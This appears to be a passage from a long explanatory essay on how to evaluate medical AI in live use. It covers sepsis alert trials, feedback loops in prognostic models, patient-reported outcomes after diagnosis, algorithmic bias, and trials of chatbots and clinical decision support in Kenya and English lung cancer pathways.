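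The usual remedy for poor calibration is to update the model with data on recent patients. In the radiotherapy example, the updated model would predict 30% survival for fast tumours. It would be well calibrated again, with an AUC of 0.70, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this might happen with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. Suppose doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and a model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Those patients then go without ECMO, and more of them die. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, doctors won't find out, because none of these patients receive it.

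A prediction can keep doctors from learning whether treatment would have helped, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction and the patient dies, the record looks the same whether or not treatment could have saved the patient. To tell these cases apart, hospitals need to know what happens to similar patients when doctors don't have the prediction.

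Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, whereas regulators' guidance has mostly focused on predictive performance. They also want developers to build models that estimate how a patient would do with and without each treatment.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis alerts are a good test of this view because hospitals use them widely and deaths from sepsis happen soon enough for studies to count them. The software scans electronic records and warns staff about patients who may have sepsis or may soon develop it. One of the most widely used models comes from Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version used one fixed formula for every hospital and that independent researchers found it performed poorly. At the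 University of Michigan, it was much less accurate than Epic had reported and gave far too many false alarms. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that learns from each hospital's own patients, but few researchers have evaluated it.

The Michigan result is usually taken as a failure, and may well have been one, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment prompted by an alert can also lower its score in live use. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom are about to develop sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent it in 20 of the 40. The records will show sepsis in only 20 of the 100, so 80 alerts will look false when only 60 were. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the alert silently or counting deaths instead.

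### Comparing a hospital with its own past

The simplest way to estimate a system's effect in live use is to compare patients from before and after the hospital switched it on. But other things change over time, and a hospital may buy a sepsis alert after an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably have been better even without the alert.

An interrupted time series can account for trends and seasonal patterns that predate the system. Researchers project these past the date when the system went live, then compare the projection with what happened. They still can't separate the system's effect from that of anything else that began on the same date, and the accuracy of their estimate depends on the accuracy of the projection.

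Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, used this method to evaluate COMPOSER, an alert they had developed at the University of California San Diego. They studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments, over 705 days without the alert and 145 days with it. The alert went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. The in-hospital death rate was 10.3% before the alert was introduced and 9.5% after. They projected that the later rate would have been 11.4% without the alert, so they estimated that the alert lowered it by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths in five months. The uncertainty interval was 0.3 to 3.5 points, or about 3 to 40 deaths.

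Less than half of the estimated benefit is an observed fall in the hospital's figures. The rest is a projected rise that didn't happen, so the result depends on the projection. Projecting a rise may have been reasonable, since the alert ran from December to April and the projection allowed for the season.

The alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. Studies of hospital records often identify infections by looking for patients who had cultures taken and antibiotics prescribed, and an alert encourages staff to do both. The two departments went from about 7.2 sepsis patients a day to 7.9. If all the extra patients had mild, non-fatal infections, the death rate would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% even if the alert had saved no one. The same effect made thyroid cancer look more survivable in Korea when doctors diagnosed more harmless tumours. It is unlikely to explain the whole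 drop here, because patients were about equally ill in both periods and the season could account for the extra cases. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department would have ruled it out.

A fuller evaluation would also have included patients the alert flagged by mistake. About four in five COMPOSER alerts were for patients without sepsis (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*). Boussina and colleagues didn't study whether these patients received antibiotics they didn't need.

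There was other evidence that the alert worked. Staff completed the recommended set of early tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a projected 48.4%, and patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded that a doctor would be told immediately. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital that treats many poor and uninsured people. They did not change significantly at the other, a specialist referral centre. If that difference is real, it supports the view that hospitals have to measure effects for themselves, even when they belong to the same organisation and use the same software.

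### Comparing patients by how staff responded

Researchers can avoid the effects of changes over time by comparing patients treated in the same months, but they then have to find patients who are alike. A 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, compared patients according to what staff did with the alert. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

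Taj and colleagues rated this study at serious risk of bias. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are clear or the ward is well staffed, and slowly when a patient has a confusing mixture of illnesses. Those patients might die more often whatever the software does. The study also compares prompt responses to an alert with late or absent ones, rather than comparing care with and without the alert.

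Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists an 18.7% reduction in sepsis deaths among the results from 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals that installed TREWS, but it links to the earlier study from five hospitals. Unless Cleveland Clinic got exactly the same result, a hospital that buys TREWS because of this figure will be relying on results from the earlier study's patients, not Cleveland Clinic's.

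### Introducing a system in stages

If hospitals start using a system at different times, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Taj and colleagues describe a 2020 study of this kind in an American network of 19 hospitals. Software calculated each patient's risk of getting suddenly worse, from any cause, and nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores and contacted the hospital's emergency team. The score crossed the alert threshold in 15,487 stays at hospitals running the programme and 28,462 stays at hospitals still waiting for it. After adjustment for how ill patients were, those at hospitals running the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (interval 10% to 22%).

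This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because a network-wide event, such as a bad flu season, affects both groups. But the hospitals that went first may have been better run.

Drawing lots for the order removes that problem. The largest trial of a sepsis alert did this, although the alert was not AI but a simple rule, triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports on about 60,000 patients in 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. The software ran on every ward from the start but hid its alerts from staff. Every two months, staff on five more wards, chosen at random, began to see the alerts, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

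Patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (interval 7% to 23%). The trial counted deaths among all patients on the wards, so counting more mild cases as sepsis couldn't have lowered the death rate. After an alert, staff who could see it were more likely to test for signs of sepsis and more than twice as likely to order fluids. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure or caught multidrug-resistant bacteria, but more had a resuscitation call, started dialysis or caught *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

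Even in a stepped-wedge trial, changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the alert, because every ward moves from no alert to alert and never back. In this trial, which had nine groups of wards and ten two-month periods, the average ward-month with visible alerts came about seven months later than the average one without. The trial period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards were turned over to COVID patients. Researchers can adjust for the date by comparing wards within the same period, but a pandemic doesn't affect all wards equally. A summary from the *New England Journal of Medicine* adds that staff were trained to respond to the alerts, so some of the benefit may have come from the training.

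The trial is good evidence that warning staff about sepsis can save lives. It can't show that AI does this better than a rule based on three signs. A hospital would need to compare the two directly to find out.

### Keeping a random group without the tool

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is to give a model to a random subset of clinicians, then compare their patients with those of the other clinicians. A hospital can also keep testing a system after adopting it, by hiding the alert for a random share of patients or shifts.

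One American emergency department tracked outcomes for 598 patients with sepsis. For 285 of them, chosen at random, doctors saw a warning from Epic's model and a pharmacist received an automatic message. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The model had performed poorly on accuracy elsewhere, but it seems to have helped patients here, perhaps because the message went to someone who could get the drugs to the bedside. The trial was small, took place in one department, and tested the model and the message to the pharmacist together.

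The larger SEPTIC trial, registered in Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, could separate the effects of alerts to nurses from those of alerts to the clinicians who prescribe treatment. It has 25,668 patients in four randomised groups, and its factorial design can test each kind of alert with and without the other.

Staff who look after both groups may apply what they learn from the alerts to patients without one, as in trials before a system's release. Randomising whole shifts reduces this only a little. A trial at a Thai hospital that randomised shifts found that 68.4% of patients had antibiotics within an hour on shifts with an AI alert, compared with 60.1% on shifts with a conventional one. With 574 patients, the trial was too small to detect a plausible difference in deaths.

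Taj and colleagues searched for studies of AI advice in live use up to the end of May 2026 and included nine. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of these were not randomised, and the fourth tested AI that reads heart tracings. None of the review's randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts had deaths as its main outcome.

Detecting a fall in the death rate from 11.4% to 9.5% takes about 4,100 sepsis patients in each group, by the formula for trials given earlier. With eight patients a day between them, the two San Diego departments would need almost three years to fill both groups, and the software would probably have changed before they finished. Twenty departments of the same size could fill them in about three and a half months.

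Pooling results is difficult in practice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that monitoring should ideally extend to health outcomes, but that organisations keep their data separately and sharing them raises privacy, technical and organisational problems. In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026), a study of sepsis alerts at four British hospital trusts, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues call for a public registry of alert tools. A registry would at least let hospitals find others that use the same tool.

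Pooling also loses some of the local detail that supporters of local monitoring wanted. The four British trusts had different mixes of patients and introduced their alerts in different ways, and an average across 20 departments could hide one where the alert does nothing or causes harm. A single department can measure within weeks how often staff respond to an alert and how soon patients get antibiotics, but it may never record enough deaths to know whether the alert helps its patients.

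## The case for letting patients define benefit

Hospitals count deaths from sepsis because almost everyone who has it wants to survive. Patients want different things from many other diagnoses. One patient may welcome a brain scan that finds early signs of Alzheimer's disease because he wants to settle his affairs while he can. Another may wish he had never been told, and the result may spoil his next two years. The developer might call both scans successful because they found the disease early. People who want patients to define benefit reply that "intended effect" leaves open whose intention counts, and that it should be the patient's.

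A patient may want reassurance, certainty, time to plan or fewer procedures, as well as a longer life. *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2021) drew on 97 studies of what diagnoses other than cancer had meant to patients, families and staff. It sorted the consequences into five groups: psychological and social effects, support from other people, planning for the future, changes in behaviour, and expectations of treatment. Most could be good or bad; a diagnosis might, for example, bring someone more support or less.

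### Turning experience into numbers

The EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its newer version, people choose one of five levels for each, which allows 3,125 combinations of answers. Researchers convert each combination into a value on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. These values come from surveys of the public, so patients describe their own health but other people decide how bad it is. For example, if the people surveyed consider ten years in some state to be worth eight years in full health, its value is 0.8.

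The SF-36 has 36 questions and gives scores from 0 to 100 on eight scales, including pain, vitality and social functioning, so researchers can see which part of a person's life has changed. Other questionnaires cover a single feeling. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory measures anxiety, and on the Decision Regret Scale people rate whether they would make the same choice again.

A large trial can detect differences too small for any patient to notice. Researchers therefore estimate the smallest change that matters, often by asking patients whether they feel better and measuring how much scores changed among those who feel slightly better. For the EQ-5D, these estimates are often between about 0.04 and 0.08.

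Suppose an AI system diagnoses an incurable illness two years before symptoms would have revealed it. The patient dies on the same day either way, but has an EQ-5D value 0.05 lower while the illness is known. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by its quality, so the early diagnosis costs

2 × 0.05 = 0.1 QALYs,

or about five weeks of full health. The time after those two years doesn't count, because by then the patient would have known anyway. An accuracy study would record a correct result, and a trial that counted deaths would find no difference. Survival measured from the date of diagnosis would even look two years longer.

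If the distress faded after three months, the patient would lose only 0.0125 QALYs, less than five days of full health. If the diagnosis instead ended the patient's worry about unexplained symptoms and raised the value by 0.05 for two years, they would gain 0.1 QALYs. Researchers have to ask patients to find out which happens. Even then, the EQ-5D has no question about planning, so it could show a loss for someone who was glad of the two years' notice.

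### Steelworkers with high blood pressure

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so it is a good condition for studying the effects of a diagnosis itself. *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (1978) reports on a screening of industrial workers. Among those told they had high blood pressure, absence from work rose by 5.2 days a year, or 80%, while absence among employees in general rose by 9%. The estimate is rough, with an uncertainty interval of about 1 to 10 days.

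Among workers who hadn't known they had high blood pressure, later absence from work was unrelated to how high it was, whether they started treatment or how well the treatment worked. The disease and the pills are therefore unlikely to explain the absences. Some workers seem to have started behaving like ill people because a doctor had told them they were ill.

*Effects of labelling on income, work and social function among hypertensive employees* (Johnston, Gibson and colleagues, 1984) followed 230 Canadian steelworkers with high blood pressure and 230 matched colleagues without it. The two groups had similar incomes before screening, but in the fifth year afterwards the men with high blood pressure earned an average of C$1,093 less. Men who knew about their condition before the screening also lost income, so a new label can't be the whole explanation.

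Later research is less alarming. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of people without symptoms who were screened for conditions other than cancer. Anxiety rose straight after a diagnosis, often to a level that would concern a doctor, but on average it fell below that level within three months. Four studies of absence, not including the 1978 one, found no significant effect overall. None of the 16 studies measured quality of life, so the review has no figure to replace the 0.05 in the example above.

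Surveys find lower quality of life among people who know they have high blood pressure. *Association Between Awareness of Hypertension and Health-Related Quality of Life* cites a Spanish survey in which women who knew scored worse on every SF-36 scale than women who had it without knowing. But the women who knew may have been diagnosed because they already felt unwell and saw a doctor. *The impact of antihypertensive treatment initiation on health-related quality of life* describes the harm from diagnosis as usually small and temporary, and notes evidence that more contact with clinicians can prevent it. If so, the same AI diagnosis could do more harm in a phone notification than in a conversation with a nurse.

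### False alarms in breast screening

Accuracy studies count false alarms but can't show how much they matter to the women who have them. *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (2013) followed 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms and, for each, two women who had normal results at the same clinic on the same day. Six months after the final diagnosis, the inner calmness and outlook on life of women with false alarms had changed as much as those of women with cancer. Three years after doctors ruled out cancer, women with false alarms were doing worse than women with normal results on all 12 psychological and social outcomes, although the evidence was strong for only four.

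In an earlier and seemingly more reassuring Norwegian study, *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 women with false positives 18 months after screening. These women reported the same quality of life as women with normal results, and 98% said they would attend again. But 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of the others. Average quality of life also doesn't show that seven women called the false alarm the worst thing they had ever experienced.

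The result can also depend on the questionnaire. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* notes that European studies using questions specific to breast screening found lasting harm, while an American study using six general questions about anxiety found only a brief rise. A woman may feel calm most of the time and still dread her next mammogram.

Women may not do what they say they will do. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports on more than 3.5 million American screenings. After a correct negative result, 77% of women came back for their next screening, but only 61% did after a false alarm that led to an early repeat scan. Other data show a drop of only about 3%, but the women who stayed away had three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings.

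An AI system that prevented false alarms might therefore do a lot of good, but nobody knows how much. *Simulation modeling for stratified breast cancer screening* found that in most models a false alarm is assumed to lower a woman's quality of life by 0.33% to 1.15% over a year, while in one the assumed loss is 11%. If 70 of 1,000 women have a false alarm and an AI system halves that number, it saves 0.1 to 0.4 QALYs using the values in most models, or almost 4 using the 11% value. All of these estimates of lost quality of life came from assumptions or interviews with experts, not from the women themselves.

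### Learning one's risk of dementia

People with the ε4 variant of the APOE gene are more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, though many never do. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Green, Roberts and colleagues tested 162 adults who had a parent with the disease and randomly chose who would learn their result. Doctors could do nothing medically useful with the result at the time, so any benefit had to come from knowing it.

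Over the following year, the two groups had almost the same average scores for anxiety (4.5 for those who knew and 4.4 for those who didn't, on a scale of 0 to 63) and depression (8.8 and 8.7, out of 60). Green and colleagues had set 5 points as a difference that would matter, and the data ruled out one that large. Distress about the test averaged 8.5 out of 75 among people who learned that they had the variant, and 4.8 among those who learned that they didn't. Carriers were more likely to say that the news had affected them badly, but no less likely to say they would take the test again. Of the people who were not told their results, 16% dropped out, compared with 5% of the others, and some were unhappy about not being told, evidently because they wanted the information for its own sake.

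These were volunteers who had talked to a genetic counsellor, and the trial excluded people who were already very anxious or depressed. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* adds that the news probably affects people with a family history less than it would others. That review also found that carriers who knew their status were more likely than non-carriers to buy long-term care insurance and to change their health habits, which is planning of a kind the EQ-5D does not measure.

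Scans can now show amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain years before Alzheimer's symptoms begin. In *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress*, Grill, Raman and colleagues (2026) studied 3,414 healthy volunteers for drug trials who had learned both their scan result and their APOE genotype. One to three days later, distress averaged 14.1 among people with high amyloid and two copies of ε4, and 5.5 among people with neither. Both averages are below 20, the score at which Green and colleagues thought distress might be serious. But scores in the first group varied widely (standard deviation 12.4), so perhaps a quarter of its members scored above 20.

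Knowing one's risk of Alzheimer's may also affect memory. *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance* (2014) found that older carriers who knew their status did worse on verbal memory tests than carriers who didn't. Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, compared 70 people who got their results within weeks with 66 who were randomly assigned to wait a year. They found no effect on depression or thinking. Among people with high amyloid, the data only narrowly ruled out a decline in thinking large enough to matter.

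Reassurance can also have a downside. In *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, 199 people answered questions before receiving their amyloid results and again six months later. Those who got good news were less anxious and depressed, but motivation to live healthily fell both in this group and among those who got bad news.

### Choosing what a system predicts, and for whom

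A health system can set out to help its sickest patients and still choose a target that leaves many of them out. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, software that helped choose American patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

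The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But health services spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equal scores had meant equal illness, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the automatically enrolled patients instead of 17.7%.

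Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions for each race would not have revealed the problem, because the software was predicting costs as its developers intended. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024, the US government told health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the use of such tools.

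For *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues later trained an AI model to read knee X-rays and predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the radiologist's grade. Black patients with knee arthritis tend to report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The standard X-ray grade accounted for only 9% of this gap, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade left out, and a model trained to copy radiologists would have left them out too.

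Evaluators also need to report effects separately for each group of patients. Suppose a system raises quality of life by 0.02 for 800 patients and lowers it by 0.04 for the other 200. Over a year, the first group gains 16 QALYs and the second loses 8, so the overall result is a gain of 8. A system that is equally accurate for both groups could still have unequal effects, because patients' acceptance of AI varies with age, gender, education and race, according to Stanford HAI. But a trial needs five times as many people to detect an effect in a fifth of its patients as reliably as an effect of the same size in all of them.

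### What patients have reported after AI-assisted diagnosis

Few studies of diagnostic AI have included patients' own reports of how they fared. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, found no trials that used a patient-reported outcome measure, although the trials did count deaths and hospital admissions. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2025, found that studies only occasionally assessed anxiety, satisfaction or fairness. These might well change a man's mind about having a prostate biopsy.

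Eye care has done better. In *Artificial intelligence and patient reported outcomes in ophthalmology*, Tran, Kandel and colleagues (2026) found 50 articles that used patients' reports to develop or evaluate AI, including 14 studies that tested an intervention. The number of these articles grew quickly from 2020 to 2024, mostly in rich countries. Tran and colleagues still consider it unclear whether AI makes a meaningful difference to patients.

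Some newer evidence is about whether people like the software. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study of an AI tool that explains test results in plain language. Of 93 people surveyed, 85% found it user-friendly and 72% thought it helped with laboratory results. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether anyone worried less or made a better decision.

Trials of this kind can be small if the AI affects enough patients. If EQ-5D values have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an average difference of 0.05 takes about 250 people in each group, compared with 10,800 in the earlier example of a trial that counted bad outcomes. But if the AI affects only one patient in 20, as in that example, the average difference falls to 0.0025, and the trial needs about 100,000 people in each group.

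### Whether patients can judge

Critics worry that patients will praise bad care. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) found that the American adults most satisfied with their doctors were 26% more likely to die during the study than the least satisfied, after adjustment for differences in health. The adjustment may have missed some illness, so this doesn't prove that satisfying patients raises their risk of death, but it makes satisfaction a poor guide to safety. Overdiagnosis makes the problem worse, because a Korean patient who had surgery for a harmless thyroid tumour might sincerely believe that the scan saved their life. Patients asked about AI may not be rating the software at all, because their trust in it depends largely on whether their clinician endorses it, according to Stanford HAI.

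Supporters reply that patients should define benefit by choosing the outcomes before the study begins, not by grading the service, and that researchers should then measure those outcomes by whatever method works best. The thyroid patient, for example, wanted to live longer, and researchers can check whether similar patients do. Satisfaction scores, which the Kenyan trial also collected, are one outcome among several.

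Questionnaires can also miss serious harm. The steelworkers studied by Johnston and colleagues reported the same psychological well-being and physical ability as their coworkers, and only the data on absence and their lower income revealed a problem. Deaths can also distort the results, because patients who die don't fill in forms. Suppose 100 patients have an average EQ-5D value of 0.70, and a missed diagnosis kills ten of them who had a value of 0.30. The average among the survivors rises to 0.74. Counting the dead as zero gives a more sensible average of 0.67, so researchers need to combine questionnaires with records of deaths.

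Patients also disagree with one another, as panels writing guidelines on AI-assisted colonoscopy have found. If half of patients would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer and the other half only at 20%, any single cut-off will suit at most half of them. A well-calibrated system can avoid this problem by reporting the risk, so that each patient can choose a cut-off with a doctor. This takes time, and the patient has to be able to discuss the choice. Someone with sepsis may be too confused to do so, in which case the doctor will have to assume that the patient wants to live.

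## Does better diagnosis lead to better outcomes?

People who judge AI by its accuracy expect better diagnoses to make patients healthier, but supporters of the other views doubt that this happens reliably. Several large trials have measured the effects of AI systems at particular steps between a system's output and a patient's health. In most of them, an improvement at one step made no measurable difference at later steps, but two hospital trials found fewer deaths.

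### From the AI to a member of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can describe symptoms to a chatbot, make sense of its reply and decide what care to seek. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten invented cases, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

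The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. When the chatbots worked alone with the full text of a case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

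People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition than people who used one, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the others did. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to the level of care people chose, and that choice probably matters more for their health than naming the condition.

Information got lost in both directions. The chatbots' replies included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the chatbots were given the whole case. People included one in their final answer in less than 35% of cases. So in at least a third of cases, a relevant condition was in the chatbot's replies but the person left it out.

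The first loss happened partly because people didn't know what to mention. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out important details in 16. In seven of those, the person supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

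The second loss happened because people couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

A better chatbot didn't necessarily help its users. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but neither chatbot's users did significantly better than people without a chatbot. High exam scores didn't ensure good results for users either. For several conditions, a chatbot scored above 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding case right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with a language model playing the patient, this simulated patient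 named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did poorly on different cases than people did. Benchmarks with simulated patients may therefore miss the difficulties that real patients have.

The participants in this study were not ill. Someone in pain may notice the important symptom without having to pick it out of a page of text, or may be too frightened to describe it clearly. The chatbots tested are also out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with it. Repeating the experiment with current models would be cheap, since the participants were paid £2.25 each.

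### From the AI to the clinician

Clinicians should be better than the public at describing a case and judging an AI's reply. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red light to indicate how serious any problem is. Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

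*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. This difference of one patient in 200 could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

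*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* then tested the tool in a randomised trial in the same network. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harmful event or error, such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, uncertainty interval 0.55 to 1.08).

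The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers had randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, to the groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the AI saw 1,088 patients in the trial and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse.

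These invented figures for two clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 72 of 2,400 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

In this example, the AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic. The AI group still has more failures overall, because 60% of its patients went to the high-risk clinic, compared with 30% of patients in the comparison group.

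The adjusted result, the trial's main analysis, is the better guide because it largely compares patients at the same clinic. It doesn't establish whether the AI helped, since the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

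A panel of family doctors rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the AI, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the panel could rate only what clinicians had written, and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The groups did not differ significantly in correct use of antibiotics for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents per patient.

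The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had shown a red light. It judged 92% of the AI's advice to be mostly or completely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. GPT-4o has since been superseded, and a newer model might give bad advice less often, but that would do little good if clinicians still followed only a fifth of its serious warnings in full.

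The choice of outcome may also have hidden some benefit. Telling a patient to come back if the fever lasts is good care, but it makes the visit more likely to count as a failure. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool were less likely to leave out a follow-up plan. Two weeks is also too short to see any benefit from finding high blood pressure.

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that many primary care patients need little treatment, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change their outcomes. In the trial, only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital. Detecting a modest change in events this rare would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

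The 826 patients who answered a satisfaction survey gave a median score of 4 out of 5 in both groups. They never saw the AI's advice and didn't know which group they were in, so the survey measured how they felt about the visit rather than how they felt about AI.

### From the result to the next appointment

After a clinician has accepted a result, the patient may still have to wait for the next test. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a trial of this step. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors at five English hospital trusts. AI software read all the X-rays, and on randomly chosen days it also flagged the abnormal ones so that staff could report on them first.

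| Median time from X-ray to | Without priority for flagged X-rays | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant. The wait for CT looks long partly because the figure includes scans patients had later for other reasons. Among scans within 14 days of the X-ray, the median wait was eight days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis was also similar between the groups.

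Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so faster reports could not have brought diagnosis forward by much unless they also changed what happened next. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial which suggested that they might. Radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) reported on chest X-rays immediately, and patients whose X-rays looked suspicious could have a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although only 49 patients had cancer.

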